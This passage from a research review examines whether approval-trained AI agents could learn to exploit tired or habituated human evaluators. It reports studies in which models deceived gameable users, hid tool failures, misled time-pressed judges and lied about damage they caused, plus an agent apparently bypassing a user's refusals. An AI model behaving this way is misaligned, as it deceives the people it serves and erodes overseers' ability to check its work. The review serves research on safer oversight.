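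The study also recorded serious safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with the detailed instructions and 1 of 72 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detailed instructions told the model to put safety and correctness first, but also to "adapt silently". Evaluators using a product with these instructions would get shorter or simpler answers without learning why.

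Arroyo Gallego and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Liu and colleagues used skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when an assistant should offer help. Well-timed help improved the accuracy of 32 people's responses by 21%. An agent could use the same signals to choose when to ask for approval, either in the evaluator's interest or against it.

### Evaluators, confidence and hurry

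No model in these experiments was told that the person it was addressing would rate its answer or approve its next action. The criticism in the Reddit experiment also concerned the user's behaviour, whereas an agent asking for approval would have to be candid about its own work. The Reddit experiment is closer to a model reviewing an engineer's design, where it might pass over a flaw to spare her feelings. A model could be tactful about other people's mistakes but frank about the risks of a command it proposes to run, or the reverse.

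This research barely covers tiredness. The closest case is a "depleted" state in PresenceBench, with readiness, flow and stability all around 20%, but the published comparisons don't report it separately. Sadness and loneliness are poor substitutes because a lonely evaluator may want reassurance, while an exhausted one may only want to finish, and a model could learn to cater to each differently.

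There is a little evidence on how a user's confidence affects feedback. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, with or without an emotional remark from the user. When the remark sounded insecure, the feedback was more positive than it was without the remark in only 22% to 43% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Joyful remarks mostly made the feedback more positive, at 46% to 66%. This suggests that a model would be harder on an insecure user. But GPT-4o mini also wrote most of the remarks and judged the replies, so the result could be specific to that model. The paper also reports no significance tests.

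Experiments on hurry have mostly measured response length. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* reports that urgent wording shortened the answers of nearly all the models it tested, by an average of 10.6% on easy science questions and 5.5% on very hard ones. A model could answer these questions correctly in fewer words, but the length of a request for approval often depends on how many risks it mentions.

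Some tests treat the omission of a warning as correct behaviour. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tests whether models learn habits from experience, including answering briefly after a user has shown impatience. The template for these questions hints that the user is in a hurry and calls for only the core answer. It also lists an optional one-line caution, marked "false". Omitting the caution is sensible when someone wants a quick sales figure, but if the request is to delete a database column, the model would use that line to mention that billing may still use the column.

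## What models learn when trained on exploitable feedback

Prompting experiments show how finished models treat a person who seems sad or lonely, but not whether training on approval would teach a model to exploit that person. Researchers can test this by training a model on feedback from people who reward the wrong things and observing what it does. A 2024 study by Williams and colleagues began this line of research, using simulated users. At about the same time, other researchers tested trained models on real evaluators, and two companies have since reported what happened when they trained chatbots on real users' reactions.

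### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, which they treated as thumbs up, and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, which they treated as thumbs down. They then started the next round with the updated model. A company could run the same cycle by regularly retraining a chatbot on its users' clicks.

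| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip, a table or a show | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
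| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky acts. Although no one had shown it how, the model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds, and its behaviour became more extreme as training went on.

Some of the set-up was artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always had a good experience. The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge from plausible feedback, so they did not measure how often it happens in real products.

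### Singling out 2% of users

In the first version of the therapy conversations, every user rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Real people vary, so the researchers next made most users prefer good advice. The rest, whom they call "gameable", still rewarded the model for endorsing what they wanted to do. Each conversation included a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The profile described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

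Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In theory, this selective strategy earns the most approval when the cue is reliable, and here a simple training method produced it.

The way training selects examples may help explain why such a small group of gameable users matters. The model learned to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, or about 6%. If gameable users, who made up 2% of all users, gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to a third of those examples. Real feedback can be skewed in the same way because few users leave ratings.

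The word "gullible" nearly reveals which users are gameable, so the researchers also tried less obvious cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to mislead the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the word "gullible". The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

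Other versions had no profile. When the user's message made it fairly clear whether they were gameable, the model again learned quickly. When the two groups' messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled after one message but had no trouble in two-turn conversations. Finally, the researchers gave both groups identical opening messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

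If only 2% of users were gameable and the two rates stayed the same, about 93% of the harmful replies would go to people who disliked them. Training would then push the model to be more selective about who gets these replies or to stop giving them. The researchers, however, expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

### Tests and remedies

The trained models often scored close to the original model on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original. This is expected of a habit that depends on a cue, because the test questions don't contain the cue. However, the habits were not confined to one topic, as a model trained on risky advice also learned to lie about bookings.

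Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the mix. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Another remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the judge worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was shown that the tool had failed and told that hiding errors from the user was deception, but it still missed much of this steering. Such a filter removes only the behaviour that the judge recognises, so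 training still rewards the rest.

The model's reasoning was also an unreliable guide. When the researchers let a trained model think in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful replies as being for the user's own good. Teaching a model good values in advance may not be enough to prevent this. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that such training at best slowed the learning of misbehaviour that was later rewarded.

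### From gullibility to fatigue

It may not matter much for the model that an engineer's tiredness comes and goes, while the simulated users were gullible from the first message to the last. When the model writes a reply, it can use only what is in its context, and the engineer's "k" at eleven o'clock is there just as a profile would be. The two-turn result suggests that a model can learn to detect a weakness during a conversation.

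The model also would not have to understand fatigue to exploit it. Liking red has nothing to do with wanting bad advice, but the model learned to use it as a cue because it predicted high ratings for bad advice. However, favourite colour identified gameable users perfectly, whereas the signs of fatigue in physicians' notes would classify only about 57% of notes correctly. A cue that weak might produce a much weaker habit, or none.

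The result also depends on how tiredness changes people's verdicts. The simulated users rewarded bad advice because their instructions made them do so. For the result to hold with real evaluators, tired ones would have to be more willing than alert ones to approve work that doesn't deserve it, and no simulation can establish that. They would also have to provide enough feedback for the difference to affect what the model learns.

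A gameable user also rated the reply immediately and never complained later, whereas the engineer may discover the damage the next morning. Training over a longer horizon could take that later discovery into account. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found harmful behaviour no more common than in short ones. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what better methods would produce.

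The booking conversations may be a better guide to oversight than the therapy ones. In them, the model reported on its own work to users who couldn't see the failed tool call, and it learned to hide the failure. This didn't require gullible users, because they had no way to check. A tired engineer could check the log but may not, which would leave her in much the same position. An agent could learn to hide its failures from everyone, or only from people whose messages suggest that they have stopped checking.

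The models were small by current standards. The researchers repeated the experiment with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and saw the same pattern. A more capable model should be better at recognising a subtle cue, but it may also be better at recognising that the behaviour is wrong, so it is hard to predict whether the problem grows or shrinks with capability.

### Convincing people who are short of time

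Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had real people judge each model's work from before and after RLHF. During training, reward models trained on human judgments, not the evaluators themselves, scored the answers. Programs were rewarded for passing two very simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

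The 35 people who judged answers were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

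After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more correct than before.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong output that people approved | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

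In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. In one example, a faulty program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

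*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) raises a serious objection to this study. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the model couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was correct and could only reward answers for sounding right.

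Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults for the questions with the general reward and switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored both faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only this one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

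*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many training systems cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person who has too little time to check it.

The critique makes it unsafe to treat these error rates as typical of RLHF, but the human results still show that people under time pressure can become worse at judging a model's output when training has favoured plausibility. The reply is more relevant to tired evaluators than to RLHF in general, since a tired evaluator may read the agent's explanation and skip the evidence, much like a reward model without the passage. But the agent can usually see the evidence, and the exchange doesn't cover that case because Chandna and colleagues removed and restored the two faults together.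 A model that knows the right answer might learn to give it, since true claims are often easier to make convincing, or it might learn to give it only when the evaluator would notice a wrong one.

None of these models had information about the person judging its work. They learned to convince hurried people in general, so they would have given an alert evaluator the same misleading answer as a tired one.

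### Approval from real users

A similar problem got through OpenAI's checks in a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. Each change in the update, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users, had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's background instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

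The trial with users was weak evidence of safety because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would do well on it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret an answer, but it would help less when an evaluator never learns what a shortened warning left out.

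*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test at Meta. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to get heart emojis from users of Meta's chatbot. They used past conversations to build a reward model that predicted which replies would get a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

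| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts was only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. Users often give a heart as they leave, and past messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The model trained on hearts said goodbye too soon, in one case to someone who had just greeted it. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

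Here a model trained on real people's reactions learned to say goodbye, bringing about a moment when people tend to be generous. An agent that learned to save its riskiest request for the end of a shift would exploit a similar pattern, but the resemblance is limited because saying goodbye requires no information about anyone's mood. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers link the gains mainly to a more cheerful tone and did not test whether the model treated unhappy users differently.

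People's ratings of an AI may not reveal that it manipulated them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Because the researchers gave the model its objective, the study shows how effective such influence can be but doesn't test whether training produces it.

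Training with simulated people can also produce text that persuades real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In a follow-up study, real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than false claims. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for the other model but fell for the first. The gain with real people is some reason to take simulated users seriously, though buying a gadget is very different from approving a deletion.

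### Emotional reactions as the reward

A developer could reward a model for how people feel instead of using their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated users who wanted emotional support. After every reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the final score became the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test that used the same kind of simulated user, while its mathematics and coding performance changed little.

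After training, the model praised and empathised far more often, but it still rarely gave advice or analysed the person's problem. Wang and colleagues regard this as progress, and some evidence supports their view. Advice from the original model usually made the simulated user feel worse, whereas advice from the best trained version made them feel slightly better. This suggests that the model had learned when to offer advice, which is a good skill for a companion. The study tested empathy, insight, advice and general ability, but not whether the model had also learned to avoid unwelcome facts.

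For one comparison, the researchers also trained models with simulated users who revealed less of their emotions and needs and were harder to please. The best model's score fell to 66.4, and a version that didn't reason before replying fell from 61.7 to 19.8. Reserved users may have given the models less to learn from, but the experiment can't separate the effect of their reserve from that of their stricter demands.

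Other systems reward the emotional effect of each reply. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) compares the effects of several possible replies in conversations about practical tasks, using the simulated user's next emotion as a reward. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of the conversation's outcome.

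Rewards based on an evaluator's next emotion would be risky for an agent that needs approval. If the agent warns the engineer that billing may still use the column, she will probably become more worried, which would lower its reward. She might thank the agent in the morning, but the reward would already have discouraged the warning. With thumbs or approvals, her mood affects the reward only if it changes her verdict. A reward based on emotion gives the agent a reason to keep her calm even if she refuses the command.

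All three of these systems learned from simulated feelings. Real voices and faces are harder to use, and a system can also respond to them without treating them as a reward. *Listen Before You Speak* (2026), for example, uses one second of video of a listener's face to plan how a synthetic voice should deliver its next sentence, but doesn't count a smile as success.

Some companies want to train models on emotional signals. Hume AI's 2024 product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, advertises a voice interface that "learns from users' reactions" and uses the slogan "Optimize for happiness". The company's later article, *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*, argues that voice models need a reward for emotional quality at every turn of a conversation, and that finding a suitable signal is the bottleneck.

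Davis, Dennler and Bobu, in *Voice Affect Co-Personalization for Robot Preference Learning*, analysed recordings from an earlier experiment in which people taught a robot, and found that the emotion in their voices depended on the person and the task. A flat voice might mean disapproval from one evaluator and concentration from another. A system that learned each evaluator's usual voice could interpret that emotion better, but it would also be better able to notice when the evaluator was tired.

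## Whether tired or habituated reviewers judge differently

An agent gains from noticing that an evaluator is tired only if tired people judge differently from alert ones. Work records can help show whether they do, but most track how long someone has been doing a job rather than how the person feels.

### Approving more of the agents' code

Coding agents submit pull requests, or proposed code changes, to open-source software projects. People then approve them, comment on them or ask for changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025.

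| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments fell by 22%, but reviewers didn't all change in the same way. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

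Between January and June 2025, reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.7% to about 39% for the agents' pull requests, but fell from 37.8% to 29.1% for those written by people in the same projects. These figures are monthly averages and don't track individuals, but they make it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general.

It doesn't rule out that the agents' code got better, which would produce the same divergence. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Let q be the share of pull requests that are sound, g the rate at which reviewers approve sound ones, and b the rate at which they approve unsound ones. The overall approval rate is then

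A = q·g + (1 − q)·b

Suppose, using invented values, that reviewers approve 45% of sound pull requests (g) and 10% of unsound ones (b). I set g low because many reviews only leave comments, so even good code often gets no formal approval. An overall approval rate of 27.9% would then mean that 51% of the pull requests were sound. The rate would rise to 42.4% if that share rose to 93% and the reviewers kept the same standards. It would also rise to 42.4% if the code stayed the same and reviewers approved about 40% of unsound pull requests instead of 10%. We can't tell the two cases apart from the approval rate alone, and an agent could get worse work accepted only in the second.

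Yu and colleagues favour habituation because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weak because the number of comments depends on how many faults there are to find as well as on how hard someone looks. The pull requests did not get smaller over the period, which is some evidence that they did not become easier to review. The number of agent reviews a person had already done also predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although each person's review count rises over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date.

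Even if Yu and colleagues are right, they have shown habituation, which can last for weeks, and not fatigue or emotion. A reviewer's latest tenth of reviews could include one written while well rested, on a Monday morning after a holiday. The dataset doesn't record hours worked, sleep or mood. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

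Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids the problem of code quality, because the planted command was plainly dangerous and approving it was a mistake however good the agent's other work had been. Blocking also declined within a session. But the testers could have been tired, habituated or keen to finish, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

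### What developers report

Developers themselves describe all of these causes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% had become less careful about them over time and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, said "I'm not going to read anything".

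In the same survey, 42.1% of developers said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. The question combined all three reasons, so the share who do this because they are tired could be much smaller. About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, which should give the engineer some protection when her agent asks to delete a column.

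However, even careful people may approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

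Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is more worrying than approving an action without close review, since many actions are harmless. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more draining were somewhat more likely to report doing this, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether the strain came before the approvals. Wu and colleagues leave open the hypothesis that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

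Both surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. They are good evidence that developers see tiredness and hurry as reasons they check less, but they can't show how many bad requests got through as a result.

### Tiredness or the timetable

The best-known evidence that tired people judge differently comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that Israeli judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

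Critics pointed out that the order of cases might explain the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued that prisoners were more likely to have a lawyer if their case came soon after a break. If lawyers help, then the later cases were weaker from the start. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. This could happen if granting parole takes longer than refusing it, because a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end each session with refusals, even if she isn't tired.

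The effect may still be partly real. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same setting and found a similar but weaker pattern. The pattern remained when they controlled for whether a lawyer was present, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. They can't say whether hunger, mood or the strain of deciding caused it. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study.

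The same difficulty applies to inferring fatigue from an agent's approval log, because evening requests may differ from afternoon ones. Researchers need cases where reviewers judge the same kind of request at different points in their working day.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses who answer calls to a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each patient needs care. Calls reach the available nurses essentially at random, so when morning and afternoon shifts overlap, nurses who have been working for hours and nurses who have just started take calls from the same mix of patients. The researchers also compared decisions before and after breaks in busy periods.

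They predicted that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often and would rate cases as more urgent, to be safe. A journal accepted their plan before they ran these tests. Neither prediction held. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no difference as if the predicted effect existed.

This is the most careful of these fatigue studies, and it should lower confidence in the general claim that tired people judge worse. Fatigue could still have a smaller effect, or an effect specific to other kinds of work. For example, it might affect engineers approving commands, because they can approve one without reading it, while a nurse has a patient on the line who keeps asking for attention.

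Other research does report effects. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One analyzed 605,835 forecasts from financial analysts, who were less accurate after issuing many in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that few studies in this field fixed their predictions in advance. Without such predictions, researchers can interpret stricter decisions as a sign of fatigue in one setting and more lenient decisions as a sign of fatigue in another.

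The direction in which tiredness shifts reviewers' decisions is crucial for an agent. The parole judges, if they were tired, became more likely to refuse, because refusal kept things as they were. For the engineer, the easy answer is yes. If tiredness pushes people towards whatever takes least effort or seems safest, its effect on oversight depends on which decision the job makes easy. An annotator comparing two answers has no obvious easy choice, so tiredness might only make their choices more random.

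### People who label data

Plenty of evidence, mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, shows that paid annotators are under strain, but very little shows how that strain affects their verdicts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of precarious contracts and pressure to keep working while distressed. Public sources rarely show how many of these workers also compare answers for RLHF, or what they had been looking at before doing so.

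That history would help show where any effect came from. If strain carries over from moderation, a person's preferences should change after a period of moderation work. If the prompts cause the strain, preferences should drift within a session as distressing topics accumulate.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure labelling quality directly over time. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. The software recorded the time of every label, so the researchers could test several explanations for the decline.

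Speed did not explain the fall in agreement, because the students sped up mostly while agreement was still high. The tweets also did not seem to get harder, judging by their length and how clearly they were in Setswana.

Two of the three students gave longer runs of the same label over time, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The later runs are only slightly longer than chance would produce, since tweets in random order, with the finished dataset's mix of labels, would have given an average run of about 1.6.

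The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread the work over more days. Fatigue and academic pressure could both have contributed to the decline in agreement. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but near-perfect agreement within a minute might mean that they sometimes sat together and talked. If so, the early scores were too high, and part of the decline reflects the end of those conversations.

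Falling agreement doesn't show that judgments shifted consistently in one direction, the kind of change that could teach a model to flatter. The study also tested sentiment labels, not preferences between answers.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue. Its literature search found no figures for how much fatigue lowers performance on specific tasks, so the system uses an assumed loss. In one example, performance worsens by 2% each time an annotator passes another workload threshold.

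### Approvals that train the next model

Mitchell and colleagues argue that weakened oversight could reinforce itself. A tired or disengaged overseer approves a plan quickly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours whatever tends to win quick approval, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer even less attentive. This can happen whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer shows that someone has checked the work.

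They call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | What researchers have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| People check less after many approvals | Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command less often later in a session | Whether tiredness, habituation or hurry was the cause |
| Developers train on the approvals | Companies have trained chatbots on users' thumbs and hearts | That hasty approvals of agents' actions enter training as successes |
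| The model learns what wins careless approval | Models learned to exploit simulated users | That they learn to exploit tired or habituated people |
| The model's new habits make people check even less | People sometimes mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy | That training strengthens this effect from one model to the next |

For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. Such an evaluation can influence which model a company releases, even if the results are not used as training data. No public record shows an engineer's careless approval being used to train a later model.

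A shorter version of the loop needs no retraining. Some researchers have proposed permission systems that predict a user's decisions from earlier ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants. If the engineer clicks through forty prompts late at night, a system that learned from those approvals might stop asking her about similar commands the next morning.

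A failed test, a reversed change or an angry complaint after a bad approval could interrupt the longer loop, because training can count these against the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files. In the reports that made clear when the user found out, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately. The true share is probably lower, since people can't report damage they never discover. The loop would be most likely to reward mistakes that nobody discovers.

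Developers also increasingly train models on feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further loss of human correction, and they may be right, but it also removes tired people's verdicts from that part of the reward, unless the models giving feedback were trained on those verdicts.

### Requests that change with the reviewer

None of these records shows a deployed agent adjusting its requests to a reviewer's state. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and sorted them by cause. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no request to adjust. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge what the command would do. The categories overlap, and none covers an agent that timed or worded a request to suit the reviewer.

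In the reports that described how the agent reacted to the harm, 11% of agents had lied about it, for example by inventing test results. But an agent may lie about such harm whether its user is tired or alert.

The nearest case comes from an interview by Salerno and colleagues. A developer refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking and carried on with the work, and the developer felt that it had found a way around the refusals. If so, the agent was responding to the developer's decisions, and nothing suggests that it was responding to the developer's feelings. It may also have found another method that the permissions allowed.

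The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agents don't do this, since the pattern would show only across many requests. Zhong and colleagues' reports describe isolated incidents, and Yu and colleagues' dataset has no information about how reviewers felt. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would probably not notice the pattern in their own work.

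## Designs that limit what evaluators reveal and detect adaptation

A model can't single out tired evaluators if it receives no information about them, and in paid annotation it usually receives none. Williams and colleagues conclude that annotators should be harder to game than users, and that Wen and colleagues' results with real evaluators probably understate what could happen with users. Faults in Wen and colleagues' training code make those results unreliable for judging the size of the problem, but the argument that anonymity makes annotators harder to game doesn't depend on them.

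This protection does not cover ordinary users, engineers who approve an agent's commands, or annotators who talk to the model they are rating.

Hiding cues matters most during training. If a cue never helps predict approval during training, the training does not reinforce responses to it. The model may still have learned from pretraining how tired people behave, and could use that information later. Hiding cues only after training is riskier, because a response the model has already learned could reappear whenever a cue is not hidden.

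### Ways to hide an evaluator's state

Developers could restore some of this anonymity in several ways.

| Design | What the model loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person converses, another rates | Cues about the person who decides | Delay, or ratings only after the conversation ends |
| Random choice of reviewer | Knowledge of who will decide | Reviewers who don't know the project |
| Fixed-form feedback | Wording, message length, typing errors | Reasons and corrections |
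| Neutral rewording of messages | Tone, typing errors | Changes of meaning |
| No names, times or memory | The hour, the person's usual style | Personal help, and tasks that depend on the time |
| Delayed or batched decisions | Control over when the evaluator decides | Wasted work if she refuses an early step |
| No voice or video | Pace, pitch, sighs, facial expressions | Speed, and access for people who find typing hard |

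No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these designs stops a model from adapting to an evaluator's state. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which the model still learned to target gameable users when they had no profile, because it could recognise them from the conversation. Deleting stored notes may therefore achieve little if evaluators still write freely.

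Separating the two roles makes the engineer's "k" useless for predicting the verdict, because someone else decides, though her agent still sees it. A company could have a colleague rate the finished conversation so that she doesn't have to wait after every reply, but this would make it harder to tell which reply was at fault. The colleague might also reward a soothing answer out of sympathy for the tired person in the transcript, which would bring back part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles for another reason, which is that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the work. An engineer who wants to go home does benefit, because approving it lets her leave sooner.

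Choosing the reviewer at random can work with surprisingly few people. In the earlier example, flattery won approval from 85% of tired evaluators but only 57% of evaluators overall, while honesty won it from 70%. Suppose the model knows for certain that the engineer is tired, but the decision goes to one of n people, including her, with equal probability. Flattery then succeeds with probability

(1/n) × 0.85 + (1 − 1/n) × 0.57 = 0.57 + 0.28/n

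where 0.57 is its success rate with a randomly chosen colleague. With two possible reviewers the result is 0.71, barely better than honesty. With three it is 0.66, so flattery no longer pays even though the model has read the engineer perfectly.

This assumes that colleagues tire independently, which is unlikely on a night shift. With three reviewers, flattery becomes worthwhile again if each colleague has more than about a 36% chance of being tired whenever the engineer is. Spreading reviewers across time zones might therefore help more than adding people in the same office. Random assignment is practical when work comes in small, self-contained pieces, as it does on the Swedish medical advice line, but harder when a reviewer needs a week of background to understand what a database column is for.

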